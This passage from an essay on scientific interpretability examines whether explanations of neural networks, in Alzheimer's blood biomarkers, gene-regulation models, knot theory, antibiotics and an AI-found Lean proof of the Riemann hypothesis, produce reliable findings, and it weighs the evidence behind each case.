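An engineer will recognise that the first term describes ordinary elastic bending and the second describes the beam getting stiffer as it bends. If F is instead the hours a student spends studying and u is the student's test score relative to the average, the equation is just as short, but nobody can say what mechanism the second term represents.

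The same thing can happen within physics. In another of their examples, a method finds an equation for the concentration c of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄|∂c/∂x|c = 0.

The first term is the rate of change over time, and the next three represent the substance being carried along, spreading out and reacting. The last term has no known meaning, even if the equation predicts new data well. By contrast, a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material may be long and ugly, but engineers know what it represents.

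Rowan and Doostan therefore propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it is a measured part of a larger model they can derive this way. Which principles count as basic depends on the field. An engineer may take the laws of thermodynamics as given, while a statistical physicist derives them from the behaviour of particles.

This is an unusual meaning of "interpretable". A neural network that computed the energy stored in a material would qualify, although nobody could follow its calculations. Under this definition, a result is interpretable if it fits into existing theory, which is one kind of outside support that Oh and Jin say a claim about mechanism needs.

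It also has the awkward consequence, which Rowan and Doostan accept, that a newly discovered basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. If a method finds something truly unfamiliar, scientists can't interpret it until they have a theory that accounts for it.

Short equations are still useful because scientists are more likely to find a derivation for one than for a neural network. Kepler had published his three laws of planetary motion by 1619 without knowing why they held. About 70 years later, Newton derived them from his laws of motion and gravity.

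## Scientific findings drawn from model explanations

Like Kepler, scientists who extract a pattern from a neural network may have found something real without knowing why it holds. The pattern may also come from how the data were collected. In several recent cases, researchers later tested such a pattern by other means, which makes it possible to separate what they learned by explaining the model from what they learned elsewhere.

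### A blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release short fragments of DNA into the blood. Many of these carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help determine which genes are active in a cell. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on a large collection of human DNA and its methyl tags. According to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* (2026), Pleiades outperforms models trained on the DNA sequence alone at tasks such as finding the elements that regulate genes. Prima Mente built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The classifier performed well, but the company couldn't tell which signals in the blood it was using.

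Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) describes an attempt by Goodfire and Prima Mente to draw a scientific finding from a model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, and Prima Mente was its customer, so both companies had an interest in the result. According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a page aimed at other customers, Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and needed to decide which were worth studying in its laboratory.

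The classifier had learned from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had Alzheimer's, and the two halves were similar in age and sex. The researchers followed these steps:

1. Train probes on Pleiades' last layer to see what it contains about each DNA fragment. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's length and methylation, but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from.
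2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, because probes can't show which information the classifier uses. Then use gradients to trace the classifier's predictions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.
3. Turn this finding into measurements that don't involve Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates.
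4. Select the most useful candidates on 100 random resamples of the training data, and keep those selected at least 90 times. Eleven remained.
5. Fit a logistic regression to the 11 measurements and test it on 25 people from a separate study.

The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's, so they put it through the same selection procedure, along with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. A classifier that guessed at random would have an AUC of 0.5.

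| Measurements used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing, but it isn't clear that it did better than the other measures. The intervals for the three single-measure classifiers overlap from 0.56 to 0.78. Overlapping intervals don't show that two classifiers are equally good, especially when both are tested on the same people. The right test would compare their scores person by person, and Goodfire doesn't report one.

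Twenty-five people are too few to settle much, as a rough calculation shows. If 12 were patients and 13 were not, the AUC is the share of the 12 × 13 = 156 patient/non-patient pairs in which the patient gets the higher score. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse 13 of those pairs and lower the AUC by 13/156, or about 0.08. Three such patients would be enough to eliminate the lead over methylation.

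Goodfire also looked at how Pleiades represents fragment length. The activations for different lengths lie along a U-shaped curve, and the researchers thought certain lengths stood out on it. One was 167 DNA letters, about the length that wraps around a single protein spool in the cell nucleus, plus a short connecting piece. This would suggest the model had learned some real biology. But Goodfire describes 167 in one passage as a point where the curve bends least and in another as a peak in its bending, so the observation is hard to assess.

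### Other possible sources of the signal

Goodfire accepts that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it reflects the disease, because of a confounder, or because of a fault in how the data were collected. The explanation can't show which is true, because the classifier would use fragment length in all three cases.

Such faults can arise in many ways with blood samples. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review, warns that collection tubes, preservatives, centrifuges and the enzymes used to prepare DNA can all significantly distort fragment patterns. If a memory clinic used one kind of tube for its patients and a university used another for healthy volunteers, a classifier could learn to recognise the tube, much as the COVID-19 networks learned to recognise markers on X-rays. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by ranking each person's genome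 regions by fragment length and using the ranks instead of the raw lengths. Ranking removes distortions that shift every region equally, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

Age is another possible confounder. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports, based on data from 1,446 people, that the sizes of DNA fragments change with age. The review of fragment research cites an earlier study that found no significant effect of age on the basic pattern, so the effect may be small. Matching the 81 people in the training data by age should have kept the classifier from simply learning age. The 25 people in the test came from a group with different ages and a different method of diagnosis. This makes the result more impressive if patients and controls within that group were also similar in age.

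The signal might also be real but not specific to Alzheimer's. Goodfire tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, and it did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.51). This is evidence against the classifier detecting nervous system damage in general, but Parkinson's is only one of the other conditions it might be detecting.

Studies had repeatedly shown that fragment patterns could distinguish cancer patients from healthy people. In *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients*, Curtis, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined people with unexplained blood clots, hoping to find those with an undiagnosed cancer. To their surprise, many of these patients had patterns like those of cancer patients, though few had the disease. Patients with lupus and two other autoimmune diseases had similar patterns, which were associated with signs of inflammation in the blood. A conventional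 cancer classifier would therefore have wrongly identified many of these people as having cancer. Earlier researchers had missed this largely because few had tested people with other diseases.

Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*. They examined DNA fragments from 1,576 people with a range of conditions, including neurodegenerative ones. They developed a classifier for liver disease on 423 people and confirmed it on another 221, nearly nine times as many as in the Alzheimer's test. The classifier seldom confused liver disease with other illnesses, so fragments can carry information about a particular disease.

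### What the explanation added

The sparse autoencoder's explanation of Pleiades suggested measuring fragment length, but the evidence that fragment length is associated with Alzheimer's comes from the logistic regression, which uses only blood measurements. The result on the 25 people would therefore be just as strong if the autoencoder had described Pleiades badly. This matters because autoencoders can find features that look interpretable even in networks with random weights.

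Goodfire describes the work as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first. The explanation did change the researchers' plans, since they had expected to concentrate on methylation. It is less clear whether they needed it. Cancer researchers had been measuring fragment length for years, and *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* describes an earlier comparison that had already found different fragment patterns in Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. Someone could have tried fragment length without interpreting a model. Goodfire overstates the finding by calling fragment length a new class of biomarker for the disease, though its systematic use of fragment length for Alzheimer's may be new.

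Goodfire says that experimental validation is under way and a publication will follow. Neither company seems to have published one by December 2026. According to the biotechnology magazine GEN, doctors at 15 sites in the UK are using Pleiades in a clinical study. The study could show whether the whole model helps patients, but it would not by itself show that fragment length is the reason.

A test based on fragment length would also compete with existing blood tests. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) notes that American regulators had cleared no blood tests for Alzheimer's before May 2025 and four by September 2026. The first of these measures the ratio of two proteins as a sign of amyloid plaques in the brain, which doctors can confirm with a scan or a spinal tap. Nobody has yet linked fragment length to Alzheimer's through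 a brain change that doctors can confirm. Doctors could still use fragment length if studies of large groups of patients showed that it made the existing tests more accurate. To learn about the disease itself, researchers would also need to find out which cells produce the unusual fragments and why.

### Which genes control which

Biologists also want to use models to discover how genes regulate one another. Geneformer and scGPT are neural networks trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

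Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes that most strongly activated each feature with five databases of known biology. About 52 per cent of Geneformer's features and 31 per cent of scGPT's matched at least one known group of genes. For example, the top genes for one Geneformer feature all take part in cell division.

Kendiukhov then switched off 50 of Geneformer's well-matched features, one at a time. In the median case, this changed the model's outputs for genes in the matching group 2.4 times as much as its outputs for other genes. The model therefore uses many of these features in its calculations. The same experiment on scGPT found no such difference, but it provides little evidence about scGPT. It used a placeholder value for every gene's activity because the real values had not been saved.

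None of this shows that the models have learned which genes control which. Two genes may be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third gene controls both. A model can use this pattern to predict gene activity in either case. Biologists can tell the two cases apart by silencing one gene and checking whether the other's activity changes.

Another research team had already silenced genes on a large scale in a line of leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov used their data to test Geneformer on 100 of the silenced genes. Of these, 48 produce transcription factors (proteins that turn other genes up or down) whose targets are listed in a database. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ran measurements from 20 affected cells through Geneformer and looked for features that changed.

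At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes, so the model's activations reflect that something has happened to the cell. But the features that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6 per cent), below the goal of at least 30 per cent that Kendiukhov had set.

One possible reason was that the autoencoders had been trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained new ones on immune, kidney and lung cells as well. Five of the 48 transcription factors passed, up from three, but none of the original three passed again. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, two or three of the 48 would pass by luck. The few successes are therefore poor evidence that Geneformer has learned even a small part of the regulatory system.

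Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoders or their training data. A companion study of the models' attention weights supports this, since it also found mainly patterns of genes being active together. But the new autoencoders rule out only one way the method could have failed. Kendiukhov used only the TopK design, which missed more than half of the true features in the harder of Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial activations. Silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left few chances for a match. The database also lists only a fraction of the real targets, so some responses counted as failures may have been correct.

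Despite these reservations, the study is a good reason not to judge explanations by how much known biology they contain. A biologist browsing the Geneformer features would find tens of thousands of sensible groups of genes, and might well take an unfamiliar group as a discovery about regulation. The gene-silencing data provide little support for that conclusion. Oh and Jin describe the same problem, in which an explanation can be faithful to a model that has learned which things go together but nothing about what causes them.

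Kendiukhov thinks future models should train on data from gene-silencing experiments, which would give them information that measurements of undisturbed cells don't contain. Biologists would still need experiments on other genes to check what the models had learned.

### A conjecture about knots

The best-known case of an explanation leading to a confirmed result comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart with invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends or stretches. Some invariants are algebraic and others geometric, and for a long time mathematicians knew little about how the two kinds were related.

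Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a neural network to predict an algebraic knot invariant called the signature from a list of geometric ones. The network did much better than guessing on knots it had not seen, which suggested that the signature was related to the geometric invariants. To find which inputs mattered most, the team calculated how much the network's error changed when each input changed slightly, averaged over many knots. Three inputs had a clearly larger effect than the rest, and a second network that received only these three predicted the signature almost as well.

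The three inputs were the parts of two numbers, λ and μ, that describe the geometry close to the knot. According to Google DeepMind (2021), the attributions guided the mathematician Marc Lackenby to a new quantity, which the team named the natural slope:

slope(K) = the real part of λ/μ.

The team first conjectured that twice the signature, σ(K), is always close to the slope, with a gap that grows no faster than the knot's volume:

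|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. Several large collections of knots supported this, but it was false. The mathematicians managed to construct special knots that broke the rule. They then proved a corrected version:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³.

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. The corrected rule allows a wide gap for such knots and holds for every hyperbolic knot, the large class the team was studying.

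The Association for Mathematical Research's *Artificial Intelligence in Knot Theory* warns that this kind of failure is common. Mathematicians have often made conjectures from simple knots and later found counterexamples among complicated ones. The network had the same weakness because it learned from the knots in its training data. No explanation of the network could have revealed what happens in knots unlike those.

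The attributions saved the team from searching through many possible combinations of invariants. They didn't need to be especially faithful for this, because if they had highlighted the wrong inputs, the second network would probably have failed to predict the signature and the team would have lost only some time. The mathematicians still had to see that one of the numbers should be divided by another, find the counterexamples and write the proof. Once they had the proof, the theorem no longer depended on the network or any explanation of it.

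### A class of antibiotics

In 2023, Felix Wong and colleagues used explanations in a similar way to look for antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of serious infections, and which were toxic to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results, then used the networks to predict the effects of more than 12 million other compounds.

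For the most promising compounds, the researchers searched for a rationale, a small part of the molecule that the network would still score as likely to work by itself. Compounds that shared a rationale might belong to the same chemical class. Bacteria have evolved resistance to many existing classes, so chemists want new classes, not just new members of old ones. A class also gives them a starting point for designing related compounds that may be safer or stronger.

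The researchers tested 283 compounds on the bacteria. Those that worked were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales. One class killed strains resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and the bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. In mice, it reduced skin and thigh muscle infections.

The evidence that these compounds work comes from laboratory tests. Most of the narrowing from 12 million compounds to a few hundred came from the model's predictions, which a black box could also have made. The explanations added a way to group the candidates, and the higher success rate within the groups is some evidence that the rationales captured real chemistry. The explanations didn't show how the compounds kill bacteria, but separate laboratory experiments suggested that they disturb the cell membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy. The results in mice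 don't show that a drug would be safe and effective in people.

This case is stronger than the Alzheimer's study mainly because the researchers could intervene. They could add a compound to a dish of bacteria and watch what happened, whereas nobody can change the length of the DNA fragments in a volunteer's blood to see whether Alzheimer's develops. Choosing which bacteria get the compound also lets researchers rule out the worst confounders.

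### A proof that needs no account of the model

Some results don't require people to explain the model. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

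Mathematicians can accept this result without knowing how Claude found it. They don't need its chain of thought, an analysis of its activations, or a record of its earlier successes, because the same 17 million lines would prove the theorem even if an unreliable model had produced them. They still have to confirm that the statement at the end of the proof is the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking program works. Both tasks are far smaller than reading the proof, and neither involves the model.

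Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued that a correct answer is not enough. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and the other medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they said that mathematicians' real goal is understanding, that solving famous problems is only a proxy for it, and that AI companies were harming the field by treating such problems as a benchmark.

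Few people outside the subject had wondered about the signature of a knot, but the knot theorem connected two branches of mathematics and gave researchers a new quantity to study. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could eventually do much more, if people can extract its main ideas. A 76,000-line version, more than 200 times shorter than the original, appeared on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too. That version is still much longer than most proofs that people read.

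The medallists' complaint is therefore a reason to explain the proof rather than the model. An account of Claude's activations might show how it came up with a step, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true needs to follow the argument. Claude could help by rewriting the argument for people, and mathematicians could check the rewritten version themselves.

Empirical science has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs. No program can verify that fragment length reflects Alzheimer's disease by checking the reasoning behind the claim. An explanation of a model is more useful there because it can suggest which of many expensive experiments to run first, but scientists still need to run them. The evidence they need depends on how they want to use the explanation.

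| Use | Evidence needed | State of the evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to test first | Candidates chosen with the explanation succeed more often than others | Working antibiotics were more common in the classes suggested by the rationales |
| Predicting a disease | Tests on large, separate groups, including people with similar diseases | The fragment-length classifier has been tried on 25 people, and on people with Parkinson's |
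| Showing that one gene controls another | Experiments that silence the first gene | Geneformer's features matched the known targets of 3 of 48 transcription factors |
| Developing a drug | Laboratory and animal tests, then clinical trials | The new class of antibiotics has worked in mice |
| Finding a mathematical rule | A proof that covers every case | The first rule for knots was false, and mathematicians proved a corrected one |
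| Accepting an AI's proof | A check of every step and of the final statement | Computer checks confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Understanding why a theorem is true | An argument that people can follow | The shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis still has 76,000 lines |
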